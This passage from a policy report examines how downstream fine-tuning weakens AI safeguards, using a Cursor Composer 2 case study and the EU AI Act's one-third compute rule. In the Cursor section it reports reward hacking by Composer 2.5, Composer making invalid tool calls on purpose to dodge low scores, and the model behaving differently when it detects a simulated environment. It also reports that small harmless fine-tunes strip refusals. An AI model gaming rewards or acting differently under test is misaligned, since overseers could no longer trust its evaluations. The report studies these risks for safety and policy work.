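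Researchers also dispute whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights, as projection methods assume. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. Like Hsu and colleagues, they took the difference between aligned and base weights. They kept its k strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U, which gives the projection P = UUᵀ. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, keeping only the part of an update inside it (PΔW) should affect the two kinds of training differently. Instead, updates in those directions had more effect than updates in random ones in both kinds of training.

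They next trained on a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful answers, and tried to remove the harm by projecting the weight update away from the subspace, leaving (I − P)ΔW. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. A third experiment compared the weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training. The harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair. They conclude that safety and general learning share the same directions, so projection can't remove one without weakening the other.

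*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports something closer to a clean separation, but only when developers add safety with a low-rank adapter. The overlap between the safety update and the model's main directions was then usually below 0.1, where 0 means no overlap. When safety training changed all the weights, the overlap was generally above 0.4. Both findings could be right, because the separation may depend on the safety training method. A downstream developer can't control the upstream developer's safety training, but it can add its own safety adapter, as SafeMERGE does.

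Projection can still help despite the entanglement. In the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, Safe LoRA removed just over half of the rise in Llama-3.1's unsafe replies and lowered accuracy by half a point. That is a better trade-off than Ponkshe and colleagues' findings suggest, possibly because Safe LoRA projects only some layers and the training data contained nothing harmful. But SafeMERGE, which adds new safety training, removed the whole rise.

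The repair itself takes comparatively little computing. SafeMERGE's final step runs on an ordinary processor, and SafeTune can apply a patch with one command. The "seconds" exclude the time needed to train the safe reference model beforehand and to test the result. SafeTune's seven test sets contain about 4,000 prompts, plus another 1,320 to check for excessive refusal. To compare five values of α, the firm would need more than 26,000 replies and a reliable way to judge them. It would also need a licence for commercial use, because SafeTune is free only for research and evaluation.

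A software company could probably hire someone for a few weeks to do all this. The greater danger is that it would do only this, because these repairs target refusals, and tests that mostly measure refusals and ordinary ability would miss emergent misalignment. Seth and colleagues also haven't tested whether a repair survives the next round of fine-tuning.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

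The clinic firm would need fewer repairs if the upstream developer could make tamper-resistant safeguards, which later training doesn't remove. Most such safeguards are designed to withstand attackers, and much of the work aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model rather than to preserve its refusals.

One approach is to remove the knowledge before the model learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data. Teaching the model that material then took more than ten times as much fine-tuning as overcoming safeguards added after training. Filtering also helps well-meaning firms, because they can't accidentally unlock knowledge the model doesn't have. But it doesn't stop the model from helping with fraud or giving a patient bad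 advice. Tse and colleagues add that a capable model can use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt.

The other approach trains a finished model to resist change. According to the Singapore Consensus, outside testers found that the best of these methods hold for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. One pass through the clinic firm's forty thousand notes, in batches of 16, would take 2,500 steps. Each of the firm's steps should do less damage than an attacker's, but harmless training can also defeat these methods. Tse and colleagues report that leading unlearning techniques failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, apparently because the techniques had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. In Seth and colleagues' tests, TAR, a well-known tamper-resistance method, was among the seven that barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

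*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps. It names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found that the modified versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. The report considers the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards uncertain. A firm choosing a model to adapt could reasonably prefer one tested this way, but it would still have to check the model's refusals itself, since OpenAI was testing for dangerous capabilities.

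### Whether developers with full access document safety

Public model cards roughly indicate whether people with the weights pay attention to safety. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tuned versions and adapters of four small models on Hugging Face: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They kept 1,298 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, such as "lora" or "refusal". They then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to judge what each card documented.

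| What the card documents | Cards | Share of the 1,298 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 82% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training data | 362 | 28% |
| Safety intent or measures | 147 | 11% |

The pattern also appears in larger models. The same procedure found safety documentation on 324 of 2,322 cards for versions of Llama-3.1-8B and on 12 of 114 for versions of Qwen3.5-27B.

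A small language model did the judging, so some of its answers are probably wrong. The safety category is also broad. In their list of models chosen for testing, Han and Takahashi record a safety note for one whose card says that its maker removed its refusals. The 147 may therefore overstate how many developers tried to keep their models safe. (Deliberately uncensored models are a separate problem, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 of them in July.)

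The census shows that safety documentation is rare among public modifications, but this is weak evidence that testing is rare too, because developers may test a model without writing it down. Many of these models are also probably experiments that nobody intended to turn into a product, while a company like the clinic firm might never publish its model.

A safety note on a model's card is also a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Han and Takahashi tested one version of Llama-3.2-1B whose maker had trained it on Nvidia's content-safety data and said so on the card. It scored 14 points lower than the original at refusing harmful requests, while another version with no safety note scored 6 points higher. If the clinic firm starts from someone else's modified model, it should run its own comparison with the original, whether or not the card has a safety note.

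## Cursor's Composer 2: a company that retrained an open-weight model

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has the machine-learning staff that the clinic firm lacks. Its research lead, Federico Cassano, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company also has tens of thousands of graphics processors. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. It made the model by retraining all of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With these resources, Cursor should be among the downstream developers most able to find and fix the side effects of their own changes.

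### How Cursor built Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion at a time. Moonshot's Kimi Team explains in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that the model contains 384 small networks called experts and activates eight of them for each word or word fragment.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team chose which model to retrain. The team compared three open-weight models on questions about programming, on reconstructing a file after many edits, and on predicting the text of Cursor's own code.

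| Test | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions (higher is better) | 68.9% | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| Errors in the reconstructed file (lower is better) | 66 | 86 | 92 |
| Error in predicting Cursor's code, in millions (lower is better) | 11.75 | 13.81 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests. Cursor says it chose Kimi K2.5 because the model had strong results overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, and does not list safety as a reason.

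Cursor then trained the model in two phases. In the first, it continued the model's pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, this time on mostly code. It then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks. In the second phase, Cursor used reinforcement learning in a close copy of its agent program. The model attempted each task several times on a simulated computer, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web.

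According to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted the tasks, while Cursor ran the program that updated the weights. Cursor therefore had the fullest kind of access and could have used any repair that requires weights or activations.

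One part of the training resembles those repairs. Cursor used a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities have moved from another's:

KL(q ‖ p) = average of log(q(x) / p(x)), over outputs x drawn from q

Such a penalty discourages a model from drifting too far from a reference model. It would not necessarily protect refusals, because it acts on the model's outputs for coding tasks. Cursor also doesn't say which reference model it used. If it was the model after continued pretraining, the penalty would have preserved any damage from that phase.

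### What Cursor measured

The technical report gives scores on two public coding benchmarks and on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. CursorBench tasks are vaguer and larger than most public ones. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a public benchmark.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 |
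|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | None | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4 (63.9 per cent) and beat Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2 per cent), at a much lower cost per task. Its gain over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whether one uses Cursor's or Moonshot's score for Kimi K2.5. The two companies ran Kimi K2.5 in different agent programs. A downstream developer that compares its own score with the upstream developer's published one may therefore be measuring the programs as much as the models.

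Cursor also tracked the best result from several attempts at the same task. Both this score and the average score rose during reinforcement learning. If the training had only taught the model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, the best-of-several score would have stayed flat. This makes it harder for an upstream developer to predict what a modified model will be able to do, because giving the original model several attempts may not reveal the modified model's new abilities.

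The team paid attention to the model's behaviour as well as its scores. It rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also watched for unexpected habits during training, and found that the model would start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or use the terminal and ignore its other tools. The team occasionally added new rewards to correct these habits.

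Another penalty discouraged wasted effort. If x is a weighted total of the words the model generates and the tool calls it makes, the penalty is

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, raising x from 0 to 3 costs 2 points, and raising it from 3 to 8 costs another 2. Extra effort therefore costs more on easy tasks than on long ones, so the model learns to be quick when it can.

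Further tests checked whether the model followed instructions, coped with interruptions, and avoided editing code when the user had only asked a question. Cursor was clearly able to notice and correct side effects of its training, but the ones it describes are mostly those that would irritate programmers and soon draw complaints from them.

### What the technical report contains about safety

The technical report gives no results for Composer 2's refusals, its willingness to help with misuse, or its dangerous capabilities. Cursor may have tested for these without publishing the results.

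The only refusals Cursor's report mentions came from OpenAI's safety filters, which blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored those tasks as zero, which is reasonable on a test of coding ability but favors models that refuse less. Reinforcement learning could also favor refusing less, because a refusal produces no working code. If some training tasks resembled cyberattacks, the model would probably have learned to attempt those tasks. Cursor doesn't report whether any of them did.

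It does describe one precaution during training. Each simulated computer was isolated from the others, and a proxy restricted what the model could reach on the internet. This limits the harm a model can do while it trains, but doesn't show how the finished model responds to a harmful request.

Cassano's account of Cursor's strategy gives some reason to test for lost safeguards. He compares a model's weights to a storage drive and wants to use all the space for software engineering in Cursor. To make room for more data, he told Sequoia, "we need to free up the weights from distractions the model may have". Nothing suggests that he counts refusals as distractions, but training with that aim does little to preserve anything that doesn't help with code.

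He also said that the model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently, trying tricks that might earn a better reward. This could also undermine safety tests, because most of them use artificial tasks. Cursor's realistic simulations would be a good place to run safety tests.

### The missing baseline

Measuring how Cursor's training changed the model's safety requires testing the original, Kimi K2.5, as well as Composer 2. Suppose that Composer 2 fulfilled 60 per cent of a set of harmful requests. If Kimi K2.5 fulfilled 10 per cent of the same requests, Cursor's training would have removed most of its refusals. If Kimi K2.5 fulfilled 60 per cent, the training would have made little difference overall, and if it fulfilled 90 per cent, the training would have made the model safer.

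Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation. Outside researchers published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* in April 2026, after Composer 2 was already on sale. They found that K2.5 had similar dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, to leading closed models but refused far fewer harmful requests. CAISI had evaluated the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but results for one model may not hold for its successor.

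Moonshot did publish one result relevant to misuse. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find a known weakness in real software from a general description. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 17.3. Cursor could run CyberGym on Composer 2 as an inexpensive first check on whether its training had also improved the model's ability to find security flaws. It would have to rerun Kimi K2.5 with the same agent program, because the choice of program affected the SWE-bench scores so much.

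Although the missing evaluation was an inconvenience, Cursor could have created a safety baseline in the same way. It had the original weights and had already run the original model on three coding benchmarks. Sending a few hundred harmful requests to each version would have cost almost nothing compared with the training.

A published baseline would still have helped, because developers could use it to decide what to test. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the US models used for comparison. A company adapting GLM-5.2 therefore knows of two weaknesses before it starts. In its documentation for Kimi K2.5, NVIDIA tells developers that they need additional testing with data from their own use case, but this general advice leaves them to work out what could go wrong.

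Even a good baseline doesn't show whether the original model was safe enough. Kimi K2.5 refused relatively few harmful requests, so further training had fewer refusals to remove, and a comparison might show hardly any change. A developer that promised only to make the model no worse could keep its promise and still sell a product that readily helps with serious harm. The developer would also need an absolute standard, such as a maximum rate at which the model complies with harmful requests.

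Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and remove the few refusals it has, so an attacker has little reason to use Composer 2 unless it is better at carrying out the attack. Its coding scores suggest it might be. But VentureBeat reported at launch that Composer 2 was available only inside Cursor, so the company can filter requests and close suspicious accounts, as OpenAI can with a fine-tuned model it hosts.

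### How the base model came to light

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi. A developer called Fynn then found an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5 in a response from Cursor's servers and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and confirmed the partnership. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about the origins of future models. The technical report names Kimi K2.5 throughout.

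If a company doesn't disclose its base model, its customers can't use what others learn about that model. Software companies that used Composer 2 could see that the April evaluation might apply to their tool, but only because Fynn had noticed a stray label. Outsiders can't count on finding such a label, since a company that wanted to hide its model's origin could rename the model.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much compute as was used to train the base model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. The share matters because, under European law, compute determines when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

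But the amount of compute used in retraining is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Guo and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples. Cursor's retraining was heavy enough that findings about Kimi K2.5 may not apply to Composer 2, but the amount of retraining isn't evidence that Composer 2 is better or worse.

### Composer 2.5 and constant retraining

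Cursor named the base model when it launched the next version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7 for Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. On a harder edition of CursorBench, it scored 63.2 per cent, against 52.2 for Composer 2. Cursor puts its average cost at $0.55 per task, compared with $4.37 for GPT-5.5 at a setting that scored 64.3 per cent.

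Cursor attributes 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute to its own training. If it counts the base's compute the way Robinson did, Cursor's own training grew from about three times the base's compute for Composer 2 to nearly six times for Composer 2.5.

A side effect of the synthetic tasks was that Composer 2.5 sometimes found ways around the work. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. Once, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the outline of a deleted function. Another time, it reconstructed another company's programming interface by decompiling Java bytecode, which means turning the machine-readable form of a program back into something like its source code.

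Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools and describes them as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They are also examples of reverse engineering, a skill that security researchers and attackers use. A company could start with logs like these to check whether its training had improved dual-use skills.

The new version also introduced a more precise way to correct behaviour. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long task, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities for its next words with the hint in place. It then trains the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication, but the method could presumably also teach refusals, with a reminder of the safety policy as the hint.

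Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' reactions, such as whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied reply. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that this can produce a new version as often as every five hours. Before release, Cursor runs each version through CursorBench and other tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.

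This process has produced unwanted behaviour as well. At one point Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward. A correction like this could also make a model less likely to decline harmful requests, and tracking the share of replies with edits would not reveal that.

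A company that releases several versions a day can't rely on a single safety test. The test estimated earlier, at about 430 prompts, would be tiny next to the billions of words and word fragments that Cursor collects for each update. Cursor could add such a test to its automatic checks, but it would need to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, many small declines in safety could add up unnoticed.

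Outsiders are less able to check. They can download Kimi K2.5, but they can use Composer 2.5 only through Cursor, so they have to test the model and Cursor's safeguards together, and Cursor may change the version before they finish. The outside results that Cursor quotes are about coding, such as third place on a coding-agent index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Nobody appears to have published an independent safety evaluation of any version of Composer. The later government tests by UK AISI and CAISI covered Moonshot's own Kimi K3.

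Cursor is moving away from other companies' models. It says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In June 2026, shortly after SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion, Cursor announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. As the upstream developer of its own model, Cursor will no longer have to work out which behaviours came from Moonshot's training, but it will have to build the safeguards itself.

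## The European Union's one-third rule and the alternatives to it

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning any company that supplies the model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under the Act, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't say how much change that takes. If the clinic firm sells its product in the EU, it needs to know whether training someone else's model on its notes makes it a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base the answer mainly on computing power.

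### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

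A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original took. If it can't reasonably estimate the figure either, it uses one of two fallback thresholds:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes such risk
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for other models, which is a third of the 10²³ at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose

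The fallback is usually stricter than the real threshold, because most models used more compute than the minimum for their class. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The real threshold for modifying it is a third of that, which is about seven times the fallback.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore be stricter for firms that modify large models. The Commission also argues that an upstream developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk. Compute used for testing doesn't count toward the threshold, so a firm can test its model as much as it likes.

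When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, either company could count as the modifier. The Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment, but says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. If OpenAI counts as the modifier when it trains a customer's model on its own servers, the result is still legally OpenAI's model and OpenAI's duties extend to it, so the company with access to the model would be responsible for it.

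The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the guidelines with an earlier draft and notes that the threshold now applies only to downstream companies. Under the guidelines, an upstream developer never creates a new model by further training its own.

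### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must document the model for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and for firms that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

These duties cover only the modification. In its answers to common questions about the guidelines, the European Commission describes the documentation as a record of the changes and the new training data. A provider at this level has no separate duty to find out whether its training weakened the model's refusals.

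The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and test the model, including with deliberate attacks. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

### What upstream developers must tell their customers

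The clinic firm has some rights even if it never becomes a provider. An upstream provider must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the Commission, this includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and integration instructions. It also includes the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider selected it.

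That would help the clinic firm connect the model to its software. It would help less with finding lost safeguards, because the list doesn't include refusal rates, the effects of typical fine-tuning, or safety examples the firm could mix into its own data. A provider could reasonably treat "refusals may weaken after fine-tuning" as a limitation it has to disclose, but the Commission doesn't list it.

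Developers don't have to supply this documentation for open-weight models without systemic risk that are released under a genuinely free and open-source licence. They must still publish basic information about the models' capabilities, limitations and use. A firm with full access to the weights may therefore receive less information than a customer who can only send prompts.

Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI released the clinic firm's base model, GPT-4.1, in April 2025, so the deadline for documenting it falls almost seven months after OpenAI plans to shut it down.

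A firm that doesn't get the required information can complain to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a dedicated channel for these complaints. The channel can help the clinic firm get only information that the law already requires.

### Two modifications measured against the threshold

The guidelines give a standard approximation for the compute used to train a large language model:

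C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a firm fine-tunes all of a model's weights, P is the same before and after, so the firm only has to compare the amounts of data.

Suppose the clinic firm fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its examples, each about 2,000 tokens long, and the model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm would train on 10 million tokens, using about one part in 1.5 million of the original compute. The one-third threshold would be 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many. If the firm used all forty thousand examples, the threshold would still be more than 60,000 times higher than its total.

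The firm can be confident of this even with a hosted model of unknown size. If the model had 10 trillion parameters, training it on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a fiftieth of the lower fallback threshold.

Yet a modification this small may weaken refusals, as Guo and colleagues found with just 100 harmless examples.

Cursor is far above the threshold. By the company's own figures, reported in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), it trained Composer 2 with about three times the base model's compute (0.75 / 0.25), or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share of the total compute as 85 per cent, or 17 times the threshold.

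Cursor may have counted compute differently from the Commission. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. This might exclude some of the compute Composer 2 used to attempt its training tasks. But Cursor would fall below the threshold only if the Commission excluded about eight ninths of its training compute.

Composer 2 may also exceed the systemic-risk threshold. Moonshot developed Kimi K2.5 from Kimi K2, which it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). K2 has 32 billion parameters active at a time, so training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If K2.5 took only that many, Composer 2's total would be four times as large, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. Moonshot's further training of K2.5 would push the total higher.

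This is a rough estimate, but the guidelines do count the compute used to train existing weights toward a new model's total. If Composer 2 is above the threshold, Cursor has to evaluate it for systemic risks, and the model's technical report contains no results from such an evaluation.

A scaffold uses no training compute, so it can never reach the threshold. It would count as no change under the rule even if it sharply lowered a model's safety scores, as one that Gringras tested did. A company that builds a scaffold may still be the provider of an AI system, which is a separate legal category. Most of the demanding duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment.

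### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported a first enforcement test of the rules over lab incidents (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). No public case yet seems to involve a company that became a provider by modifying someone else's model.

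The EU has also amended the Act. The changes took effect on 27 July and postpone many rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). 高 gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment leaves the core duties of model providers unchanged, according to Your AI Reference, which described the political agreement in May. The one-third rule therefore appears to stand, although the Commission can revise its guidelines without changing the law.

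### Arguments for and against the rule

The main argument for the rule is certainty. The clinic firm can do the calculation before it starts training, without hiring a lawyer or an AI specialist. A vaguer test might discourage it from adapting a model at all, and Williams and colleagues point out that regulation tends to burden small companies most. They also worry that if too many firms had to produce safety cases, there wouldn't be enough experts to do them well.

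The regulator's capacity is also limited. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is too few to examine thousands of fine-tuned models, but checking a few dozen upstream developers is more realistic.

The main argument against the rule is that compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards. More training compute generally allows a model to learn more, so the amount used helps estimate possible gains in capability. It is a poor guide to whether refusals have weakened, because training on a few hundred examples can weaken them. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and doesn't claim that it measures safeguards.

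The rule can also miss gains in capability. The low-compute fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues studied would fall far below the threshold, and scaffolds and longer reasoning need no further training.

The wording leaves some room to correct this, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modifier has significantly changed the model. The Commission could therefore argue that a firm that removed a leading model's safeguards with very little compute had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But the Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as using more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that used less could reasonably conclude that it is not a provider.

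The rule doesn't require modifiers to do anything their access prevents. A firm below the threshold needs only a rough estimate of its training compute, while a firm above it has enormous computing resources and will usually have the weights. But the rule avoids the access problem by exempting from safeguard requirements nearly all the firms whose changes might remove a model's safeguards.

### Adding a search for likely harms

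In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold but adding a second test. A firm below the threshold would still become a provider if "consequence scanning" revealed a major risk from its modification. Hacker and Holweg were writing about the Commission's earlier draft, which had the same threshold.

Consequence scanning means working out whom a change might harm and how. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, a method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. A tool that searches an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but one that searches a nuclear regulator's files might not, even though neither involves any training. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would normally pass too, while fine-tuning on hateful or heavily biased text would not.

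Hacker and Holweg reject two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise, which they think would overburden firms without the staff to run the tests. The other would assume that small modifications are harmless, which they call technically incorrect because a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

Their own test only partly solves that problem, because a firm can't scan for a harm it doesn't think of. The clinic firm would probably list wrong doses, missing allergies and leaked records. It would see no sign in forty thousand ordinary medical notes that the model might start helping with fraud, and the Alpaca instructions would look harmless too. The firm could discover the change by prompting the model, but it would first need a reason to try.

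Elsewhere in the paper, Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. If the scan always included this comparison, the firm wouldn't need to guess that refusals were at risk. Prompt access would be enough, as long as the original was still available.

They also suggest a voluntary store of original models, so that people could still make the comparison later. OpenAI is unlikely to hand over its weights, but under this plan it could instead show its evidence confidentially to a neutral third party.

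Many more firms would count as providers under the hybrid test. Hacker and Holweg say that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback should generally count as a substantial modification, even below the compute threshold, unless testing shows that the risks haven't changed. The clinic firm could therefore become a provider by having doctors rate its model's draft notes and training the model on those ratings.

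To keep this manageable, they want the EU to create duties between the present extremes. Firms that make substantial modifications would assess the risks before release. Others would only scan for consequences and keep records, and small firms could use templates. A template could easily include an instruction for the clinic firm to test refusals, although someone with more expertise would have to write the template.

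### Duties on modifiers

Williams and colleagues set out three broad options, which a government could combine. The first is to regulate modifiers directly. This would let a regulator step in when a modification is dangerous and tell well-meaning firms what it expects of them. The table applies some possible duties to the clinic firm, assuming it fine-tunes a hosted model.

| Duty | Could the clinic firm comply? |
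|---|---|
| Register the modification | Yes |
| Add its changes to the upstream documentation | Yes, if it receives that documentation |
| Compare refusals before and after training | Yes, if the original is available and the provider permits the test |
| Test for new dangerous capabilities | Rarely, because it lacks the specialists and can't switch off the provider's safeguards |
| Restore weakened safeguards | Partly, with filters or with safety examples that the provider accepts |
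| Report incidents | Yes, if it learns of them |

Direct regulation is therefore workable for some duties but unrealistic for others. A law requiring every modifier to "test and mitigate" would impose both kinds, and a small firm might sign a statement it could not check. The clinic firm would have more ways to restore safeguards if it had the model's weights, but it would still lack the staff to test for dangerous capabilities.

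### Duties on upstream developers

The second option is to make upstream developers responsible for likely modifications. Rules could require them to test fine-tuned versions of their models before release, monitor customers' training, vet customers or leave a larger safety margin. Many already do some of this, and they have the access and expertise that the clinic firm lacks.

These duties work best for hosted models, because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or recall downloaded copies. That developer could still test typical modifications before release and publish the results, which would help every firm that later downloads the model.

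Williams and colleagues warn that upstream developers might respond by banning useful modifications or storing large amounts of customers' data. A company might also avoid the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the risky training. One suggested restriction would block fine-tuning above 10 per cent of the original compute unless the developer ran extra checks. This has the same weakness as the one-third rule, because it would not cover the clinic firm, whose training on 10 million tokens would use about 1/150,000 of the compute allowed under the limit.

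Another suggestion is for the upstream developer's licence to prohibit modifications likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, such as fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards. But modifiers may not know which modifications would do this. The clinic firm, for example, can't tell in advance whether training on its notes will weaken safeguards. It could obey a ban on particular data or a limit on the number of training passes, but a ban on a side effect would be useful only with a test for that effect.

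### Liability and voluntary guidance

The third option is to add no new regulation and rely on liability law, voluntary guidance or both. Liability applies after harm happens, so it can cover failures that no regulator thought of. It also spares firms whose modifications never hurt anyone.

The EU recently updated its Product Liability Directive to cover software and AI explicitly, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, and it makes defects easier to prove in some complex cases. Other harms, such as defamation and discrimination, fall mainly under national law.

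Hacker and Holweg want "substantial modification" to mean the same thing in the directive and the AI Act. Every new provider would then also be a new manufacturer. But the Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability, so the clinic firm can't assume that staying below the one-third threshold protects it. The firm also sells its own software, and a court might well treat it as the manufacturer of that software however little it changed the model.

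Suppose the clinic's message service gives a patient dangerous advice. Under the approach that Hacker and Holweg propose, someone would send the same request to the original model many times:

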